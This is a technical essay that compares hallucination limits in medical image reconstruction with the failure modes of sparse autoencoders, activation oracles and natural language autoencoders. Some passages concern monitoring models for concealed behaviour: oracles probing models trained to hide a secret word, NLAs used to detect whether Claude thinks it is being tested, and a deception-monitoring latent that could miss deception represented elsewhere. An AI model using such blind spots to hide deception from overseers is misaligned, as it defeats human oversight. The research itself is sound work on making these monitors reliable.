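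$\mathcal{T}$ can contain the test images as well as the training images, so the result is not about overfitting, where a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. A method can pass every test its developers have and still hallucinate on most of the images it is later used on. But the theorem only shows that classes with this property exist, not that the brains of a hospital's patients form one, and the class in the proof is far more artificial.

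### Accuracy against stability

When two images have slightly different measurements, a method can avoid detail transfer by reacting strongly to the difference. The other no-free-lunch theorem states the cost. Suppose that $\Psi$ is continuous, that it reconstructs both $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ with an error below $\eta$, and that $\lVert \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}') \rVert \le \eta$. Then the Lipschitz constant of the method near the measurements of $\mathbf{x}$ is at least

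$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}' \rVert - 2\eta}{\eta} .$$

For the images (2, 2) and (3, 1) in the two-sensor example, with $\eta = 0.01$, this comes to about 139. Such a method distinguishes the images when the readings are perfect. But if the pixels are (2, 2) and noise raises the second reading by 0.01, the method outputs (3, 1), which again contains a false detail. The theorem also covers a method that is right about $\mathbf{x}$ but badly wrong about a similar image. The wrong output then replaces $\mathbf{x}'$ in the formula, and the method is again unstable.

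A null space is not necessary for this trade-off. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues studied problems that have enough measurements but are ill-conditioned. In *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (2022), they prove that if a method has an error of at most $\eta$ on perfect measurements, some small noise $\mathbf{e}$ raises its error to at least

$$\lVert \mathbf{A}^{\dagger}\mathbf{e} \rVert - \eta .$$

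The matrix $\mathbf{A}^{\dagger}$ converts a change in the measurements into the change in the image that would explain it. With the two sensors, it converts an error of 0.01 in the second reading into an image change of (1, −1).

Gottschling and colleagues prove that harmful noise is "not necessarily" rare. Any random noise that can take every value has some chance of causing a hallucination, and for suitable Gaussian noise with a small mean, that chance can be made arbitrarily close to certainty. The proof of the second result centers the noise on a harmful error and makes its spread very small, but scanner noise does not usually behave this way. In one example closer to practice, they added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to a heart scan, and a network removed a feature of the image while the result still looked realistic.

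They also measured the trade-off directly, in an experiment based on other researchers' work. They trained three networks of the same design on images of ellipses, using about 17% of the spatial frequencies. The first network trained on perfect measurements, the second on slightly noisy ones and the third on very noisy ones. They then inserted text, which none of the networks had trained on, into a test image. The first two networks reconstructed the text accurately and the third did not. But when they searched for the most damaging noise for each network on ten images, the first network was the least stable and the third was the most stable. Adding noise during training is an easy way to make a network more stable, but the network may then lose real details that it has never seen.

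### The target of training

The two-pixel problem with one sensor also has a best compromise. Suppose the only possible images are (3, 1) and (2, 2). The answer (2.5, 1.5) is wrong by 0.71 in both cases, and every other answer is further from at least one of the images. A network that exactly fits a training example with pixels (3, 1) is wrong by 1.41 when the true pixels are (2, 2). The compromise never appears as a target in the training data, because each target is a real image. If the difference between the two images, (1, −1), were a lesion, the compromise would show a faint lesion in both patients, although only one has it.

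Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that, for many classes of images, no reasonably stable method with a small enough error on the training set achieves the lowest possible worst-case error. The limit of 0.71 is half the distance between the two images that share a reading. *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) derives accuracy limits that apply to every method and, in linear problems, depend on the null space. Similarly, according to *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025), the lowest achievable average error is between half and all of a suitably averaged distance between images that the measurements cannot distinguish.

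### Why sparse methods are not exempt

The proof of detail transfer applies to any method, including compressed sensing, which involves no training on past scans. A common form of compressed sensing searches the images that fit the measurements for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, usually after converting the image into a form in which most values are near zero.

This preference can also create false details. Suppose a sensor counts the second pixel twice, so that $\mathbf{A}$ is (1 2), and the true image is (4, 0). The sensor reads 4, but it would also read 4 for the image (0, 2). The method outputs (0, 2) because its values add up to 2 rather than 4. Both images are equally sparse, with one bright pixel each, but the output has the bright pixel in the wrong place.

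Sparse methods can be unstable too. Earlier researchers had concluded that small errors that ruin a network's output don't affect sparse methods, but they had tested sparse methods only with errors designed for networks. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, searched for damaging errors separately for each method, using ten knee scans at fourfold acceleration. Errors designed for the sparse method greatly reduced its accuracy but had only a mild effect on a standard network, and the reverse was also true. The sparse method was worse than the networks at recovering small abnormalities. These tests measured instability and lost detail, so they don't show that sparse methods add false anatomy as often as networks do.

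Gottschling and colleagues in fact argue that sparse methods are usually safe from the hallucinations in their theorems, provided that $\mathbf{A}$ meets a condition called the robust null space property. For a vector $\mathbf{c}$ in the null space, and any set $S$ of at most $s$ of its entries, the condition requires

$$\lVert \mathbf{c}_S \rVert_2 \le \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{s}}\, \lVert \mathbf{c}_{S^c} \rVert_1 , \qquad \rho < 1 ,$$

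where $S^c$ is the set of remaining entries. In other words, an invisible change must be spread over many entries and can't be concentrated in a few. The sensor (1 2) fails the test even for $s = 1$. Its null space contains (2, −1), in which one entry is larger than everything else combined.

A case with three pixels and two sensors passes for $s = 1$. One sensor measures the sum of pixels 1 and 3, and the other measures the sum of pixels 2 and 3, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). If exactly one pixel is bright, with a value of 4, the readings are (4, 0) for pixel 1, (0, 4) for pixel 2 and (4, 4) for pixel 3. These readings are all different, and choosing the reconstruction with the smallest sum gives the right answer each time.

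The guarantee holds only if a single pixel is bright. If pixels 1 and 2 both have a value of 4, the readings are again (4, 4), and the method outputs a single bright pixel in position 3, where the true image is dark. Gottschling and colleagues would not count this as a hallucination, because nobody should expect the method to work on an image outside its class. That convention is reasonable for a theorem, but a doctor looking at the image would still see something that isn't there. They also argue that when sparse methods fail on real images, the errors tend to look like artifacts rather than anatomy, which makes them easier to recognize.

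### When the true class of images is known

The three-pixel case works because no two images in the class differ only by a change in the null space. Any class with this property allows exact reconstruction from perfect measurements, even if the null space is large. If the two pixels in the first example were always equal, a reading of 4 could only come from (2, 2). *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems* (Bourrier, Davies and colleagues, 2013) shows that whether a good method exists depends on both the class and the operator. A method that is safe for one class of images may therefore be unsafe for another on the same scanner.

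The first no-free-lunch theorem also includes a positive result that supports the same point. For the same classes on which a method hallucinates, Gottschling and colleagues construct an algorithm that reconstructs every image to within $\delta$. The algorithm first checks whether the measurements exactly match those of an image in $\mathcal{T}$. If they don't, it uses the tiny difference to calculate which of the variants produced them, and selects a network that outputs that variant. It uses different networks for different inputs, whereas the method that hallucinates is the same for all inputs.

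The algorithm needs exact measurements, because a little noise would hide the differences it relies on. It also needs a complete description of the class, including the invisible detail. A hospital has only noisy measurements and a collection of past scans. Those scans don't describe every possible brain, and a rare lesion may never have appeared in them.

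## How far the imaging argument carries over to activations

If we ignore noise, the equation behind sparse autoencoders, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, has the same form as the one for a scan. $\mathbf{x}$ is again an activation, the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the dictionary's directions, and $\mathbf{z}$ lists their strengths.

| Medical imaging | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Activation |
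| Unknown image | List of active features and their strengths |
| Forward operator, known from physics | Dictionary, learned from activations |
| Prior learned from earlier scans | Preference for few active latents |
| Complete scan, available for checking | No equivalent in a real model |

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions always has a null space, so the proof of detail transfer applies to SAEs too. How much this matters depends on whether two different sparse lists of coefficients ever produce the same activation.

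### One feature or two

Three directions in a plane are enough for this to happen with two sparse lists:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0,\ 1), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\ 1) .$$

Suppose that a model uses $\mathbf{d}_1$ for red things, $\mathbf{d}_2$ for triangles and $\mathbf{d}_3$ for warning signs. The activation (1, 1) could be a red triangle in a geometry book, with the first two features at strength 1. It could also be a warning sign at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Mixtures fit as well. For any $t$ between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, the list

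$$\mathbf{z} = \left(1 - \tfrac{t}{\sqrt{2}},\ \ 1 - \tfrac{t}{\sqrt{2}},\ \ t\right)$$

reproduces the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction term of the loss is zero for all of them. The strengths add up to about $2 - 0.41t$. This sum is 2 for the red triangle and falls steadily to 1.41 for the warning sign. The sparsity penalty therefore selects the warning sign every time, including when the model was processing the geometry book. An SAE that may use only one latent has to give the same answer.

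Sparse image reconstruction failed in the same way in the earlier three-pixel example. If red triangles are rare and warning signs are common, the penalty usually gives the right answer. But it depends only on the sum of the strengths, regardless of how common each one is.

### When a sparse list is unique

The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 dimensions. Their null space therefore has at least 71,424 dimensions, or 31 for every number in the activation. The MRI scan with a quarter of its frequencies had three null-space dimensions for every measurement.

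A large null space does no harm if no two sparse lists differ by a vector in it. This depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (one is a combination of the others). Suppose two different lists, each with at most $k$ active latents, produce the same activation. Their difference is in the null space and has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ directions must be dependent. If $k$ is less than half the spark, this can't happen, so at most one list with $k$ or fewer active latents can produce a given activation. In the plane the spark is 3, because $\mathbf{d}_3$ is a combination of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for lists with a single active latent.

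Any 2,305 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are dependent, so the spark of Gemma's dictionary is at most 2,305. Randomly chosen directions reach this maximum, and lists with up to 1,152 active latents would then be unique, well above the 80 to 320 that Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs to use. But a single direction that is exactly the sum of two others lowers the spark to 3 in any number of dimensions. This would happen if the direction for a "red triangle" latent were the sum of the directions for red and for triangles. The uniqueness guarantee also assumes perfect reconstruction. If a small error is allowed, directions that are almost dependent cause nearly the same ambiguity, as in the ill-conditioned imaging problems.

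Spark is also impractical to compute for a large dictionary. Coherence is much easier, because it involves only pairs of directions. It is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of them, and mathematicians write it as $\mu$. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if a list reproduces the activation with

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active latents, it is the sparsest one possible, and minimizing the sum of the strengths finds it. For the three directions in the plane, $\mu$ is 0.71 and the right-hand side is 1.21, so the guarantee again covers one active latent.

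Crowding sets a lower limit on coherence. According to a result by Lloyd Welch from 1974, $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions satisfy

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}} .$$

Among 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest pair must have a similarity of at least 0.0205. Even a dictionary that achieved this minimum would have a guarantee for at most 24 active latents, well below 80. With random directions, the closest pair would have a similarity of about 0.13, which reduces the guarantee to 4 active latents.

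The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these numbers don't show that SAEs fail. The condition guarantees recovery even for the worst list, built from the most similar directions, and most lists are easier. Donoho and Jared Tanner later calculated how many active entries a typical list can have before minimizing the sum stops working. For a random dictionary of this size and nonnegative strengths, their threshold is roughly 380. By that standard, 80 to 320 active latents is reasonable.

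The calculation assumes that the dictionary is random and already known, and that activations are exactly sparse. An SAE's encoder computes each latent with one weighted sum and a threshold instead of carrying out the minimization, so it may miss the best list even when that list is unique. The researchers also chose the range of 80 to 320 themselves, and nobody knows how many features Gemma has active on a typical token.

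### Learning the directions too

Because an SAE has to learn $\mathbf{D}$ as well as $\mathbf{z}$, one activation is of little use. A dictionary containing that activation as a direction would explain it perfectly with a single latent. The evidence has to come from many activations together, and without sparsity even these aren't enough. For any invertible matrix $\mathbf{R}$,

$$\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} = (\mathbf{D}\mathbf{R})(\mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{z}),$$

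so the dictionary $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{R}$ reproduces every activation as well as $\mathbf{D}$ does. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives because $\mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{z}$ usually has few zeros. It can't determine the order of the directions or their lengths, but neither affects what a latent means.

Michal Aharon, Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved in 2006 that data can determine a dictionary uniquely, except for the order and scale of its features. Their proof needs a dictionary with a high enough spark and more than $k$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ features. With 73,728 features, there are 2.7 billion possible pairs, and the number of possible combinations of 80 active features has 271 digits. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens.

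This condition is also stricter than necessary. In 2014, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra published an algorithm that recovers a dictionary from a practical number of examples. It requires low coherence, features that occur almost independently, and at most about $\sqrt{n}$ of them active at once, which is 48 for Gemma. Other algorithms tolerate more active features. But features in real text are far from independent. For example, legal terms tend to come with formal English. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, a single latent for their sum would reproduce every activation just as well as two separate latents, and more data would not separate them.

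None of these theorems applies to an SAE trained in the usual way. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAE designs on artificial activations with known features, some much rarer than others, and every design missed more than half of the features.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A scanner leaves out most of the data, but a researcher can record every number in an activation. An SAE's reconstruction may differ from the original activation, but the researcher can calculate exactly where and by how much. The false structure that matters is therefore in the list of latents and in how researchers interpret them.

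In medicine, a lesion is either in the patient's brain or not, even if the scanner can't detect it. But in the example with three directions, the later layers of the model receive (1, 1) for both the red triangle and the warning sign, so they can't distinguish the two either. For that one token, it's not obvious what would make one description true rather than the other.

Evidence from outside the activation can help. If earlier layers added "red" and "triangle" in separate steps, or if a later layer responds to $\mathbf{d}_1$ whenever something red appears, with or without a triangle, then the description with two features explains more of the model's behavior. But this evidence could be mixed. SAE researchers have to agree on what counts as a hallucination before they can count hallucinations the way imaging researchers do.

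The priors also differ. The sparsity penalty only favors using few latents at low strengths, whereas an imaging network's prior includes knowledge of anatomy. The SAE does learn its dictionary from particular texts, which is how a latent for Wikipedia citations can arise. Still, the encoder can turn that latent on only when a weighted sum of the activation's entries is high enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue that such simple operations presumably have less capacity to hallucinate, but they did not test this.

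### Language models that describe activations

Some newer tools replace the list of latents with English sentences written by a language model. These tools resemble the imaging networks more closely than SAEs do, because a language model has a very detailed prior about what texts contain.

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one from a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle receives a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take one of the studied model's activations, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation after the second layer, and add the two together. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. The questions cover a model's instructions, whether a review is positive, and which words come just before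 or after the activation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question about it. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a copy of the model called the verbalizer turns one activation into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the original text. The verbalizer then gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. On three Claude models, the explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8.

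Both tools can find information that is really there. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

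### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) produced a close equivalent of false anatomy in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They invented people with countries, foods and hobbies, and trained the decoder, but not the model under study, on these facts. They then gave the model text containing the people's names and used the decoder to answer questions about those people from the model's activations. None of the facts were in the model, so a faithful decoder would have scored zero. Two types of decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.50, depending on the question.

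Luck explains some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers and one of the decoders got many attempts. But even a correct guess was not information the decoder had read from the activation. When the researchers taught another set of invented facts to the model but not to the decoders, both decoders scored zero on every question. Later oracles did better on a related test that assigned real foods and countries to invented people. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles scored about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 for facts they had never been taught.

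Li and colleagues also ran a simple control on a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses. They gave the same language model the original text without the activations, and it matched or beat the decoders on average. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the decoder learned anything about the model's internal state, because the decoder may have recovered the text from the activation and answered from general knowledge.

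### Confidence and repeated questions

An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words, and they were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles gave numbers that didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one.

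Asking the same question repeatedly works better. Over twenty attempts, the correct answer in that example had 75% agreement and the wrong one 10%. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, used agreement as a filter. Their oracle's accuracy on secret words was 46.6% without the filter and 94.3% when at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, but only 19.4% of the items met that threshold. They also improved the training, raising a score for avoiding hallucination from 68.8% to 84.6%, but report that their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

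Checking whether repeated attempts agree identifies guesses that change between attempts. It would probably not catch the errors that Li and colleagues induced, because a decoder that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time. A network that always adds the same vessel to a scan would also pass the check.

### False statements in natural language autoencoders

Researchers can check an NLA's statements about the text that the model was reading. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 falsely claimed that the passage mentioned a particular source. Such errors were typical. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) quotes figures showing that 64% of that NLA's claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of its claims about people and other entities and 24% of its claims about details.

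Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For a passage that gave a singer's real name, one NLA gave three different names, all wrong. An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation, since it might describe what the model expected to read next, but that can't explain wrong names for someone the passage had already named.

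A language model that saw only one of these explanations could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same with further training in their Claude models. Training might have been expected to remove false claims, because deleting them hurt the reconstruction less than deleting true ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstruction improved.

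Zhang and Turner found that reconstruction depends little on whether the descriptions are true. They trained an ordinary NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a second one that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. The ordinary NLA reached an explained variance of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the training stage that rewards reconstruction.

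Training did remove useless content. Zhang and Turner started another NLA off ending every explanation with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and the demand disappeared within 100 training steps. The false descriptions could survive because they still helped the reconstructor. Most of them quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the false details may have varied with the topic in ways the reconstructor could learn. If an NLA described every text about dogs as being about submarines, the reconstructor could learn that "submarines" means dogs.

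Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, not that the description is true of it. They apply this objection to Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect whether Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this belief appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same change would occur if Claude represented the prompts as artificial-looking but had no belief about being tested. Their objection also applies to the explained variance of SAEs.

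Changing the reward reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Lek and colleagues built a version called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. This rewards the verbalizer for ruling out possible activations even when their average stays the same, which the usual reward does not do. On the same three open models, 61% to 73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% to 84% under the usual reward.

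## False features produced by the sparsity penalty

An SAE's training loss can produce false latents, even though an SAE, unlike a natural language autoencoder, has no language model to supply false details. Under common conditions, a distorted dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, so more training moves the SAE away from the model's features. Researchers have demonstrated this on artificial activations with known features and have looked for the same distortions in SAEs trained on real models.

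### Feature absorption

A latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on "snake". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this failure to features that form a hierarchy. For example, "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is its child, because the word "short" always starts with S but most words that start with S are not "short".

The parent feature has direction $\mathbf{f}_1$ and the child feature has direction $\mathbf{f}_2$, where the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is $\mathbf{f}_1$ on an ordinary S word and $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ on "short". A faithful SAE has one latent for each direction. On "short" both latents fire at strength 1, so the latent values in the sparsity penalty add up to 2.

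The SAE can lower this cost by changing both latents. The decoder direction of the "short" latent becomes $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$, and the encoder direction of the S latent becomes $\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2$. On "short", the S latent's encoder now computes

$$(\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

so this latent stays off. The "short" latent fires at strength 1 and reproduces the whole activation by itself. Nothing changes on other S words. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the cost on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1.

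Partial absorption also pays. If a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction moves into the child's latent, the expected sum of the latent values is

$$(2 - \delta)\, p_{\text{both}} + p_{\text{parent}},$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{\text{parent}}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so training favors complete absorption whenever the child occurs at all. With probabilities of 5% and 20%, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs require decoder directions of length 1, in which case the absorbing latent has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1. The sum still falls, to 0.27.

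Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both, while the latents for the other two features remained correct. If the common feature's strength varied, its latent sometimes fired weakly on these inputs instead of staying off. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of penalizing their values, showed the same fault because absorption leaves room for another latent within the limit.

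To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers used a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They examined the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in Gemma Scope, an earlier public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they chose the latent that best matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. They then measured precision, the share of the latent's firings that were on words starting with the right letter, and recall, the share of words starting with that letter on which the latent fired. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and a high L0 had the opposite effect. No SAE matched the probe on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

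One SAE had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81, so its precision and recall were both at least 0.68. This latent fired on most S words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

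Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had little effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent. The reconstruction therefore did encode the first letter of "short", but in a latent that most people would label only with the word itself.

Chanin and colleagues counted absorption on a token if the probe found the right letter, all the latents for that letter stayed off, and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the parent feature's direction or the main latent fires weakly. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has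 moved the letter information to another token.

A latent used to monitor for deception in general could similarly fail to activate on specific kinds of deception that have their own latents, and its usual examples would not show that it misses these cases.

### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse with width, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have a different fault. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, it can lower its loss by mixing parts of the missing features into the latents it has. The reconstruction term of the loss causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty.

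Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the same parent and child, with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. The parent occurs alone three quarters of the time and with the child one quarter of the time. If the latent's direction is exactly $\mathbf{f}_1$, the SAE reconstructs the parent perfectly but always misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.25. Tilting the direction to $0.96\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.29\,\mathbf{f}_2$ adds a small error when the parent is alone but removes more than half of the error when both occur, so the average falls to 0.17. The tilted direction is a compromise, like the answer of (2.5, 1.5) in the two-pixel problem.

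A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't solve this, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as the correct one. A stronger penalty can help when two features are correlated but each also occurs alone, because a latent that mixes them then fires more often. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty again makes no difference.

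In real models, Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training the original and enlarged SAEs on the same text. An old latent that contains part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions.

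On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE came to respond to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages mainly use to link to style sheets. This fits the parent-and-child pattern, since style sheets are only one of the things "rel" can link to.

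### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that reduces absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has several nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each includes all the latents of the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the S latent stayed off on "short", that dictionary would reconstruct the activation badly, so the loss discourages this.

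But the smallest dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the child's direction to a parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave each dictionary's loss an adjustable weight so that the two effects could cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary produced almost perfect latents.

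They then trained five nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents. Giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on measures of feature splitting, classification and targeted concept removal. Higher weights worked better on a fourth benchmark, which measures the removal of spurious correlations. The researchers had expected its results to match those of the concept-removal benchmark and could not fully explain why they didn't.

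Adjusting the weights reduces both faults without eliminating either. A single weight can't always balance every parent with its children, and the researchers suggest that future designs could learn a separate weight for each latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested design also does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

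### Too few active latents

An SAE with a wide dictionary can still learn mixed features if it is allowed too few active latents at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting this number, L0, incorrectly makes the learned directions wrong. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, since a higher L0 gives a more accurate reconstruction and a lower one gives a simpler description.

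In their smallest test, they created five features, with two active on average, and made one correlate with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but limited it to an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the correlated one.

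When the researchers made the correlations negative, the added components became negative too. They warn that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative Harry Potter component, because texts rarely combine the two.

A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct. An SAE with an L0 of 5 got every latent wrong. Its squared error was still lower, at 2.73, than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true dictionary and the same limit. When only five latents may fire but about 11 features are present, latents that combine correlated features can reproduce more of the activation than latents that each represent one feature.

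This result undermines a standard way of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary did, even though their latents bore little resemblance to the true features. A researcher who relied on the plot would therefore have chosen the trained SAEs over the true dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic for choosing L0 when the features are unknown. Each activation lacks most features, so its projection onto most decoder directions should be near zero. A direction that mixes several features is more likely to have a large projection, because it overlaps with every activation that contains any of them. The diagnostic sorts the projections of many activations onto all the decoder directions and takes a value partway down the list, about halfway for a language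 model. A lower value indicates less mixing. In the toy model with 50 features, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, using many values of L0. The diagnostic rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that limit a simple classifier to a few latents. The diagnostic and the benchmark also agreed for Llama-3.2-1B. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including some for much larger models, so their latents may be more mixed than they look.

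This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but it doesn't show that 200 is the true number of active features. The diagnostic's lowest value for layer 5 was in a long, almost flat stretch of the curve, at a higher L0 than the bend. Finding the bend also requires training a series of SAEs.

There may not be one correct L0. In layer 12, an SAE with an L0 of 750 had more projections close to zero than one with an L0 of 200, but it also had a separate group of large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiment, which used different SAEs, latents for first letters in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers had the highest F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50, and the best value differed between letters. A researcher who wants one latent per letter might choose a much lower L0 than the diagnostic recommends.

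### Latents that split in larger dictionaries

Researchers have also hoped that a large enough SAE would find a definitive list of the model's features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that latents tend to split as the dictionary grows. A smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

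*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger dictionaries converge on a canonical set of units, defined as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Most of the paper's SAEs decompose GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and have between 768 and 98,304 latents.

One test of completeness was to insert individual latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the latent added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so it was counted twice. Both outcomes were common. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and its errors did not come only from describing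 the same features more coarsely.

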